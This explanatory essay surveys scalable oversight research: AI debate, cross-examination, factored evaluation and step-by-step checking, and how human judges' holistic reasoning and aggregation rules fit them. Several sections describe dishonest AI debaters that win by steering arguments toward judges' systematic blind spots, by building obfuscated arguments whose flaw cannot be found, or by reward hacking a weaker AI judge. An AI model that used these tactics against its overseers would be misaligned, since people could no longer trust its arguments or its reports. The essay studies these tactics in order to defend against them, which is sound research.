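# The mismatch between how AI arguments are decomposed and how human judges reason

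## What it means to judge an argument in parts or as a whole

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to judge directly. The problem arises because developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, which pushes the systems towards work that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell good work from bad, training rewards whatever looks good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the full output of an autonomous AI agent can be very hard even for an expert to judge.

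In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can do some tasks themselves, so an AI system can learn by imitating them. They cannot do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when these are done well. In still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to spot, even with an explanation. The usual proposal for these is to break them into smaller tasks. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight as turning a hard problem into easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. For example, hardly anyone can vouch for a proof of several thousand pages, but a person can perhaps check a single inference in it.

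The proposal assumes that the judge (the person, or sometimes the weaker AI model, that gives the verdict) can settle small claims one at a time, and that these small verdicts add up to the right verdict on the whole argument. A good deal of psychology suggests that people, left to themselves, instead judge a case by how coherent it is as a whole.

### Three methods

In debate, as Irving and colleagues set it out, two AI systems state opposing answers and take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The judge's instructions can be as simple as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first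 has no reply, Bali wins. The judge sees only one line of argument, not everything that bears on the choice, and a debater who abandons that line, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses. A variant called cross-examination narrows the judge's job further. One side writes out all its work, the other points to one alleged error, and the judge checks that. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed.

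Factored cognition means solving a hard task by splitting it into small tasks, each done by someone who sees little of the rest. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can hand up to a hundred pieces of the work to fast copies of yourself, who each get fifteen minutes and a hundred copies of their own. The group could take on questions far beyond any one member, though no member would need to know the big picture. When the task is to judge an argument, this approach is called factored evaluation. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tried it on claims about film reviews. An expert read a review, made a claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with quotations. Some participants saw a subclaim with its quotations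 and any rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely it was if all the subclaims held. Nobody who judged a step saw the other steps. Ought regarded this as the main difference from debate, where the judge usually reads everything before picking a winner.

Step-by-step verification applies to reasoning that already comes in lines, such as a worked solution in mathematics. The judge checks each line, not only the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labelers marked the steps of AI-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, including steps that were subtly misleading or technically valid but poor suggestions. One of the problems concerned a fraction whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator.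 If the solution calls the numerator *x* and then gives the denominator as 3*x* − 7, a labeler can approve that line without knowing where the solution is heading.

### Local checks and holistic judgment

In a local check, a judge decides whether one claim or step holds, using only the material needed for that claim. A holistic judgment is a verdict on the whole case that the judge reaches without combining separate verdicts on its parts. Most everyday verdicts on people and stories are probably closer to holistic judgments.

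Judging an argument in parts can give a different result from judging it as a whole. Suppose a former employer writes in a reference letter that Ms Hale kept the firm's books for three years, that she was never late, that clients liked her, and that the firm passed its audit every year. All of this is true, but the employer leaves out that an outside accountant had to redo her books each spring before the auditors came. A clerk who phones to confirm the dates and asks for the audit certificates will mark every sentence as correct, even though the letter is thoroughly misleading. This is an omission error, in which the fault lies in what the argument leaves out, so every stated claim may pass its check.

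An experienced recruiter reading the same letter as a whole might notice that it recommends a bookkeeper without saying whether her accounts were accurate. She might also like its warm tone and hire Ms Hale immediately. Reading a whole case can help a judge notice what is odd about it, but the writer may also charm the judge.

Sometimes no single part of a text contains its merit. One film review in Ought's experiment has a paragraph about a decent woman named Ruth who puts up with one rudeness after another until she snaps. No sentence in it reveals much about the quality of the film, but the whole paragraph is positive. A judge who saw only one quoted sentence would have very little to judge by.

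A smaller question can, however, be harder to judge than a larger one. Irving and colleagues give the example of an amateur watching a game of Go between strong players. The amateur can easily tell who won but has great trouble telling which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game on the board. A check is easy when the judge has a reliable procedure for it, such as counting to determine the winner in Go.

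### Three mismatches

Criticism of these methods tends to run together three separate problems.

Judges may not perform the local checks that a method relies on. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could open with a falsehood the judge already accepts, and that no reply would then shift the judge. They also described a judge who has to approve an inference that is simple in form but full of unfamiliar terms from advanced algebra. Someone who has never met the terms could in principle see that the inference follows, but Irving and colleagues expected their own readers to feel uneasy about relying on this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often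 the person carries out the check wrongly. The check is at fault if the clerk dials the number printed on the letter and reaches a friend of Ms Hale's, whereas the clerk is at fault if he reaches the right firm but writes "confirmed" beside the wrong date.

Some parts of an argument are also still hard to judge after it has been split up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, note that current oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct judgment on every subtask. Their counterexample comes from safety research, where somebody has to decide how relevant a given experiment is to whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may well disagree on such questions.

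The fault may also lie in no single part, as with Ms Hale's letter. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is safe. Together they look overwhelming, but suppose all ten rest on the same assumption about how such systems work. If the assumption is wrong, they all fail, and a reviewer who approved each paper, including its stated uncertainties, would have had no occasion to notice the shared weakness. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a narrower version of the problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model of cross-examination, a debater has to report accurately on each point but can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The judge can still reach the right verdict, but they worry about everything else the debater can convey along the way. Their model shows how much freedom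 a debater has while being accurate on every point, though it does not show true statements producing a wrong verdict.

The remaining problem is the aggregation rule, which turns verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole and may be quite unlike the way people reach an overall view. Ought used a weakest-link rule, under which an argument passes only if every step does. Debate has a similar rule built in, since a debater who offers several arguments loses if the opponent exposes a flaw in one of them. Irving and colleagues suspected that judges would find this unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the moving one.

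Suppose the clerk finds that Ms Hale left in May, but the letter gives June. Under a weakest-link rule, the letter fails. Most employers would overlook the error, and they'd probably be right to, since it's only a slip about dates. In a mathematical proof, no error should be overlooked, because one false step can invalidate everything after it.

An experiment on one of these problems may reveal nothing about the other two. For example, training the clerk to phone more carefully will reduce his errors but won't help with the outside accountant.

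### Does splitting discipline the judge or starve the judge?

Researchers who favour local checking can answer much of this by saying that the judge's natural habits matter little because the method is meant to replace them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes debate protocols as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. On this view, judges can be taught to reason in a way they ordinarily wouldn't, just as people are taught long division. The striking results in mathematical models of debate depend on judges who do very little but do it correctly. Relying on judges' habits also has risks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems on human approval, the errors that survive are the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. This applies to small checks as well as large ones, but an overall impression seems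 easier to manipulate than the check of a subtraction.

Judging an argument in parts works only if judges can keep to the part in front of them. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge loses very little. In practice, they thought, judging so few statements at a time feels less natural, and people might do it badly.

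The opposing view is that splitting an argument destroys information. A judge who sees only one fragment cannot tell how far two pieces of evidence overlap, what a witness avoided mentioning or whether a reviewer enjoyed the film, because these are facts about the whole. Irving and colleagues accept part of this. They write that many judgments require weighing several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. As a workaround, they propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other be free to attack any part of the summary. They were confident that this works when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but unsure whether it works in general.

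Defenders of splitting can reasonably reply that a relation between parts can itself become a part. Ought's participants who saw a main claim with its subclaims were judging such a relation. Someone could likewise write down "these ten papers do not share an assumption" and give that claim to a judge. But the new claim may be as hard to judge as the original question. To check even a short claim like "This letter leaves out nothing an employer would want to know", a judge would need to know all about Ms Hale.

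Debate has an advantage here, because an opponent who knows about the outside accountant can bring him up. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate adds to judging an answer in isolation by drawing out information the judge would otherwise lack. Checking a solution line by line involves no such opponent. Bowkis and colleagues propose a sensible test for any of these methods, whether each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They call the answer an open question for the safety research they have in mind.

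### The call for experiments on people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued early on for settling such questions by experiment. They asked whether people are good enough judges and said they didn't know. They guessed that debate acts as an amplifier. A judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once somebody points it out would reach answers they couldn't reach alone, while a judge who accepts whatever confirms the bias would end up worse than before. There might be a threshold between the two, and nobody could tell which side of it people fall on.

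AI systems at the time could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in every role, with one debater assigned to lie. They insisted on skilled debaters, because if debaters were picked at random, the honest side might win even though it would have lost to practised liars.

Irving and Askell had also tried a few informal debates, which they did not offer as data. In one, about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal, a layperson misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. Judging individual statements carefully does not help a judge who has the wrong question in mind. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt throughout, and all the judges, including several who only read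 the transcript, identified the honest debater.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* on research on human judges at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, done in response to the call. More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. There is still little research on human judgment, though many methods depend on it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, call the cognitive and social properties of these human judgments "strikingly under-examined" in *AI alignment is a human problem*. AISI lists as an open problem whether experiments with human debaters can reproduce the benefit of cross-examination.

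## What the mathematical models of debate ask of a judge

The case for debate began in complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Researchers in this field can prove what a debate will achieve if the judge does certain things, and those conditions define the judge's job.

### One path through the tree

Every debate that two sides could have about a question can be drawn as a tree, with the question at the root, the possible answers branching off it, the possible replies branching off the answers, and so on until the turns run out. Irving and colleagues treat this entire tree as the reason an answer is right, but it is far too large to show anyone. A single path down the tree can still be evidence about the rest if strong players chose every turn. Similarly, the best move in Go depends on an astronomical number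 of continuations, but a single game between two copies of a very strong program is evidence about which move is best.

The judge can ignore the branches that nobody took by assuming that if Alice had a better reply, she would have used it. Irving and colleagues base the whole approach on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they treat whether this is true in a particular setting as an empirical question. Under their rules, a debate ends when one side gives up on changing the judge's mind, not when the judge feels certain. In their holiday example, the judge might have felt sure of Bali, then of Alaska, before hearing that the passport could be expedited.

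The judge may have very little to do in a debate about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, and says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. These add up to her false total, so at least one of them must be wrong, and her opponent Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits that half in turn, Bob points to a wrong part again, and after about seven rounds Alice is defending a single false claim, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge, who has only had to check addition so far, finds that 91 is divisible by 7 and gives Bob the win. For the primes below a trillion, the same debate takes about forty rounds.

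Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in P, which computers can solve quickly. If one debater may propose an answer, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn adds another level to this hierarchy of problems. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

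The theorem applies when debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. It also lets the mathematician choose the judge. For any problem in PSPACE, there is some polynomial-time judge with which the debate produces the correct answer. Nobody can choose human judges this freely, and Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy for debates with people.

### Checking a single gate

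The judge in that theorem may read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of it the judge needs to read. Its main tool is cross-examination, which it applies to Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates. Each gate takes two bits (zeros or ones) and produces one bit by a fixed rule, such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". The last gate gives the answer.

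Suppose Alice claims that the answer is 0 and Bob claims that it is 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob then names one gate whose value he says doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge looks up the values Alice wrote for that gate and its inputs, and applies the gate's rule. If the gate's value doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. Bob also wins if he names the last gate and Alice has written a 1 there, because she has then conceded that the answer is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

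A circuit with three gates shows why this works. Let the inputs be 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 outputs 1 if the first two inputs are both 1, gate 2 outputs 1 if either of the last two inputs is 1, and gate 3 outputs 1 if either of the other gates does. The correct values are 0, 1 and 1, so Alice's claim that the circuit outputs 0 is false. If she reports gate 2 correctly, her 0 for gate 3 contradicts it. If she reports gate 2 as 0, gate 3 looks consistent, but gate 2 contradicts the inputs, which she can't change. In a larger circuit she can choose where to lie, but the value she reports for at least one gate must contradict that gate's inputs.

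To find out which gate Bob means, the judge reads log₂(*s*) bits, where *s* is the number of gates. Three more bits give the gate's value and its two inputs, so the total is

log₂(*s*) + 3.

For a circuit of a million gates, log₂(*s*) is just under 20, and the judge reads about 23 bits, while Alice has written a million bits. Doubling the circuit's size adds one bit to what the judge reads.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read. They prove that if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂(*n*) bits, and that letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three. Their main theorem is that O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some constant times log *n*, are enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. They add that inputs of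 a million bits need only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That figure is a little optimistic because the constant matters. If the judging procedure takes *n*² gates, their formula gives about 43, which is still very little reading.

The proof starts with a debate whose judge reads everything. It represents that judge's procedure as a circuit, where each gate is one step of the judge's reasoning. Alice carries out the procedure and records the result of each gate, and Bob names one gate for a new judge to check.

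This setup removes much of the difficulty of judging an ordinary argument. Alice, Bob and the judge all know the circuit, so they agree in advance on what a complete argument contains. Alice has to fill in every gate, so she can't commit an omission error. Ms Hale's former employer, by contrast, could leave out the outside accountant because no rule specified what a reference letter must cover. The judge also never has to decide whether a step is relevant or how strongly it supports the next one.

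However, nobody can write out a person's judgment as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens to the number of queries when the judge is an opaque system, or when the protocol has to consult people about values.

### The person as an oracle

Theorists usually model people as oracles, black boxes that answer questions without revealing how they reached the answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes the standard set-up. A procedure *M* would settle the question if run in full, usually by splitting it into a tree of smaller questions, and a human oracle *H* would answer the questions at the leaves. Because running all of *M* would take far too much work, the debate skips most of the tree and is designed to reach the answer that *M* would have given.

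The guarantee for a debate therefore depends on a theorem and a separate assumption. The theorem can show that the debate agrees with *M*(*H*), the result of running *M* with answers from real people. The assumption is that *M*(*H*) is safe, and most questions about human judgment concern this assumption. According to Irving, designing *M* includes deciding when to consult people, how to train them and whether they hear counterarguments.

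*H* can be wrong in two ways. If *H* answers the same question differently from one day to the next, *M* can ask several times and take the most common answer. If *H* is consistently wrong, repetition won't help, and *M* has to find other questions that avoid the error. Irving thinks this would be hard for *M*. He proposes starting from a procedure that would be safe if *H* made no systematic errors, then adding protection against a limited number of them.

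*H* is assumed to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. To handle these errors, Irving adds a rule called Bob rejection. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable, and if the debate reaches one of them, he replaces the human answer with any answer he chooses. If Alice's case depends on the mistakes people really make, Bob can mark exactly those questions. He can also mark questions that people answer correctly, so a true claim wins only if the argument for it would survive any set of errors of that size. Irving notes that this works for debaters with unlimited computing power, but that it is less clear whether it works for realistic ones.

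It also leaves open which questions the fraction is measured over. People might err on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but a trained debater has no reason to stick to those. If people get ten thousand out of a million questions wrong, a debater who learns which ones can steer every debate towards them. The judge would then be wrong nearly all the time, despite an error rate of 1% on the full list. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions, which humans ordinarily receive, from the induced distribution, which debaters produce once they play well. Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, though they may not know the natural one. The limit on errors remains an assumption for both distributions.

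Bob also can't, in practice, list all the questions he rejects. Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob, named Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the human, Cliff decides whether to reject it, and a random sample of questions shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving had no firm solution to that.

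Wei Dai, replying to the post, asked how anyone could choose ε. An experiment can measure how often people are wrong only if somebody knows the right answers, and for many important questions nobody does. Irving replied that, in some cases, teams with more expertise and more time would give more accurate answers. Comparing ordinary judges with these teams would give some information about ε, but it would also require knowing the distribution of questions, which he admitted is hard. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He said this option wasn't "amazing" but expected to need it.

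Neither answer removes the objection. Comparison with a better team reveals only the errors that the better team avoids. Raising ε until the system stops working finds the largest ε the system can tolerate, which may give much less protection than human error requires.

Dai also worried that if Alice argues that a particular computer program will eventually stop running, Bob can reject every answer that bears on it, since these make up a tiny share of the answers about all possible programs. Similarly, all the questions anyone could ask about Ms Hale would fit easily within 1% of the questions that clerks answer, so Bob could reject every answer about her and no argument for hiring her could win. The protection seems to suit claims whose support is spread over many kinds of question, but it would make claims about one person or one event very hard to defend. Irving's reply didn't address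 this.

### Debaters who look for the judge's mistakes

The first debate experiment contains a small example of steering. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen bright pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. They then used it to judge debates between two AIs, which took turns revealing pixels. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit it had to name in advance. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, so the debate helped a great deal.

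With random pixels, the judge's mistakes had been scattered fairly widely, but the successful lies in debate were concentrated on two digits, 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably to blame, because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't correct a judge who mistook a digit for an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke.

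In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, makes the corresponding argument about people, that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that what matters is how judges do on the worst claims an adversary could steer them to, rather than on average.

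Cross-examination makes this more serious because a single local check by the judge can decide the whole debate, so a liar needs only one false step that the judge will reliably approve. A short transcript doesn't prevent this, since a judge who reads only 23 bits may still misinterpret one and give the wrong verdict.

Voudouris proposes replacing the judge with a jury as a partial remedy, and argues that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If three jurors each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and err independently, their majority will be right about 78% of the time. But shared biases can make a jury less accurate than its members. If a debater has found a kind of question on which each of these jurors is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right about 22% of the time. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also ask how diverse a jury should be,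 whether its members should talk to each other and whether it should include AI models.

### Flaws that nobody can find

So far Bob has always known where Alice's mistake was. He would if he had unlimited computing power, but real AI systems don't. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments." *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains that a dishonest debater can produce such an argument efficiently, but the opponent can't refute it efficiently.

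Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with a hundred subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to work. Exactly one is false, and it looks no different from the others. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he has worked out the answer another way, but he doesn't know which subclaim is false. Alice may not know either. If Bob picks one at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. If he has to pick correctly at three such layers, his chance falls to one in a million. Even a judge who makes no mistakes will nearly always see Bob challenge a true subclaim, and will rule for Alice.

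This is a failure of the debaters rather than the judge, but it changes the judge's task. In the original model, an unrefuted argument was probably sound. Once obfuscated arguments are possible, Bob may fail to find the flaw in an unsound argument just because the argument is long.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way around the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and no longer has to name the false one. The prover then has to challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. An estimator who suspects an error somewhere among a hundred subclaims can express this by lowering all the estimates slightly.

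The protocol works only for stable arguments, meaning that small errors about the subclaims don't change the conclusion. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a writer who does not work on debate, draws attention to one way to make an argument stable, which is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that questioning the human oracle can't establish that the evidence is independent, and leave this as an open problem. The ten safety papers that all rest on one assumption would wrongly count as ten independent pieces of evidence here too.

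The protocol also has weaker guarantees than earlier ones. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, it ensures honesty on average over many questions, so some individual answers could still be wrong. Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy Alice uses, but the reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way, which makes it harder to learn.

The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob may object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which one is false. The debate then moves to that subclaim, and a person judges the one that remains at the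 end.

The paper's example is a statistical assumption that the parties agree to accept if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 are correct and support the assumption. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, a single false claim could have removed the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it might have been only one in fifty. The protocol lets Bob reject that argument as too fragile.

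Bob's chance of catching a false claim depends on the fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (rho), which measures how easily an argument's conclusion can flip without much change to any single subclaim. The protocol gives Bob at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to a false subclaim at each level, so in a debate with *d* levels he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. When Alice claims two thirds of the papers, ρ is 4. With three levels, that probability is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions, each ending in at most one human judgment, would catch the false claim 95% of the time. Checking every leaf of a tree with 99 branches at each of three levels would take 970,299 judgments. The paper proves that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better if it treats human judgment purely as a black box.

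When an argument needs every subclaim to be true, as a long mathematical proof written as a list of steps does, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and random sampling takes almost as much work as checking them all. The protocol works better for arguments with more evidence than they need, so it suits the social sciences better than algebra.

In this model, people judge the claims at the leaves, where the correct answer is defined as whatever the human oracle returns. The theorem therefore doesn't model human error, and if people share a mistaken belief about a leaf, honest play will reproduce it. People also have to accept the paper's aggregation rule, which it calls the one-step aggregator. In the example, the rule is that an assumption is justified if most papers support it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* assumes that the aggregator is simple, that everyone agrees on it at the start, and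 that people can easily verify that it gives the right answer whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. Alice loses immediately if the aggregator rejects her breakdown, even if the breakdown is correct but hard to verify.

This is a large assumption. Whether a majority of papers justifies accepting a statistical method depends on the quality of the journals, whether the papers copied each other, and much else. An expert could well find each paper easier to assess than the rule that combines them.

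### Evidence that has to be weighed

Since a debate follows only one line of argument, Irving and colleagues would have one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works in the prime-counting debate because Alice's total summarises a hundred small facts. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, so Bob can always find a half to challenge next.

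Other kinds of summary don't have this property. Suppose Alice sums up Ms Hale's letter by saying that the candidate is strong, and Bob thinks this is too favourable. He may agree that she was punctual, that clients liked her and that the firm passed its audits, but think these facts shouldn't count for much when the letter doesn't mention the accuracy of her books. The debate won't reach this disagreement by zooming in on any one fact. Bob could challenge the weighting, but then the judge has to decide how much each fact should count, which is most of the original question.

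Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. The researchers wanted experiments before relying on this, since people often find probabilistic arguments difficult. Some reasoning might also need a method of combining evidence that is new to the judge, and a debater would first have to persuade the judge that the method was sound.

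They also found a case in which every local check passes but the whole answer is wrong. Suppose the debate is about a process that involves chance, and Alice has to describe a typical outcome. She describes a hundred coin tosses that all come up heads. Whichever toss Bob points to, the judge will find heads plausible, even though the probability of a hundred heads in a row is about one in 10³⁰. Here Bob could ask the judge to look at the number of heads instead, but Irving and colleagues didn't believe that such processes always have a simple feature that exposes the error. They left the design of a natural debate protocol for these processes as an open problem.

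### A few bits or the whole transcript

The judge in most experiments has a different job from the judge in these theorems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, each of two AI debaters made three contributions of up to 100 words. The judge read the debate, chose between two statements and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Neither debater had to narrow the dispute to one step, and the judge could weigh the six contributions in any way. Accuracy at this kind of holistic judgment is weak evidence about whether people could carry out the single check that cross-examination requires.

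The 2018 theorem allows its judge to read everything, but that judge follows a procedure that the mathematician chose to suit the problem. The later result, which reduces the judge's reading to a few bits, works by writing that procedure down. A person who reads a transcript and forms an impression has no such procedure for Alice to copy out or Bob to point to.

Experiments with AI judges can depart from the theory in the same way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which a weaker AI model judges a stronger one. The judge had to work out answers independently, which is much harder than checking one alleged error, and the researchers acknowledge that this gives up some of the theoretical advantage of debate. They also think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what debaters can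 do.

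## How verdicts on the parts combine into a verdict on the whole

Suppose a judge is never careless and is perfectly calibrated, so that 95% of the steps they rate as 95% likely to be true are true. The judge can still reach the wrong verdict on a whole argument if the rule for combining the local verdicts doesn't suit that argument, and training the judge further won't solve this.

### When every step has to hold

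Take an argument with twenty steps whose conclusion depends on all of them. The judge rates each step 95% likely to be true, and the truth of one step has no bearing on the truth of another. Every step passes, so a weakest-link rule accepts the argument. But the probability that all twenty steps are true is only

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36.

Nearly two thirds of the arguments that pass in this way contain a false step. Their conclusions may still be true, but the arguments haven't established them. The judge correctly rated each of the twenty steps very likely, but then treated them all as true. For the whole chain to be 95% likely, each step would have to be about 99.7% likely.

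The figure changes a great deal if the errors are correlated. If all twenty steps rely on the same table of data and are wrong exactly when the table is wrong, the chain is 95% likely to hold. But if exactly one step is always false, with each equally likely to be the false one, the chain never holds, even though each step is still true 95% of the time. Rating the steps separately therefore shows only that the chain's probability of holding is somewhere between 0 and 95%.

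To narrow this down, the judge has to rate each step assuming the earlier ones are true. If the first step is 95% likely and each later one is 99% likely given those before it, the probability that all the steps are true is 78%. A judge who sees only one step can do this, but somebody has to tell them which earlier claims to assume.

### When the evidence converges

A weakest-link rule can also be far too strict. The usual measure of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. To update the odds on the claim, one multiplies them by this ratio. Suppose there are ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the odds start out even. The final odds are

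2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 to 1,

which is a probability of over 99.9%. Any one piece alone gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. A judge who sees one piece and may accept the claim only if it is at least 90% likely will refuse, and so will nine colleagues with the other nine pieces. A weakest-link rule then rejects a claim that is almost certainly true. Four of the pieces together would have passed the threshold, at 16 to 1.

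Each judge loses information by turning a ratio into a yes or no. A judge with worthless evidence would also have refused, so ten refusals look the same whether the combined evidence is overwhelming or worthless. If the judges report their ratios instead, someone can multiply them to find how strong the evidence is as a whole.

Multiplying is correct only if the pieces are independent once we know whether the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If a man who resembles the defendant walks past one camera, he probably walks past the other too, so the second recording adds little or nothing to the first. If all ten pieces of evidence were copies of one recording, the odds would stay at 2 to 1. Correlation can make a chain of steps more likely to hold than multiplying would indicate, but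 it can make converging evidence much weaker.

The verdict on the whole also depends on the starting odds, which no single piece of evidence contains. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a suspect has a 1% chance of being the murderer before any evidence comes in. His blood type matches a stain at the scene. A match is certain if he is guilty and 6.3% likely if he isn't. A witness also says he was nearby, which is 70% likely if he is guilty and 40% likely if he isn't. Both items count against him, but together they raise the probability of guilt to only about 22%. Most people would probably guess higher. When one debater summarises the evidence for the other to challenge, as Irving and colleagues proposed, somebody still has to do this calculation correctly.

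### When several judges vote

Methods that split an argument often give the parts to different people, which creates a problem even if everyone reasons logically. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from legal scholarship. A court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant broke it (*q*). Three judges vote as follows.

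| | *p*: valid contract | *q*: breach | *p* and *q*: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This result, called the discursive dilemma, arises because different people make up the two majorities, and only Judge 3 belongs to both. List and Pettit describe a starker case with three premises, in which three workers have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these, so every premise wins two votes to one, though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

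Majority voting isn't uniquely at fault. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the individual verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
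- Collective rationality: the group accepts each proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows logically from what it has accepted.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*".

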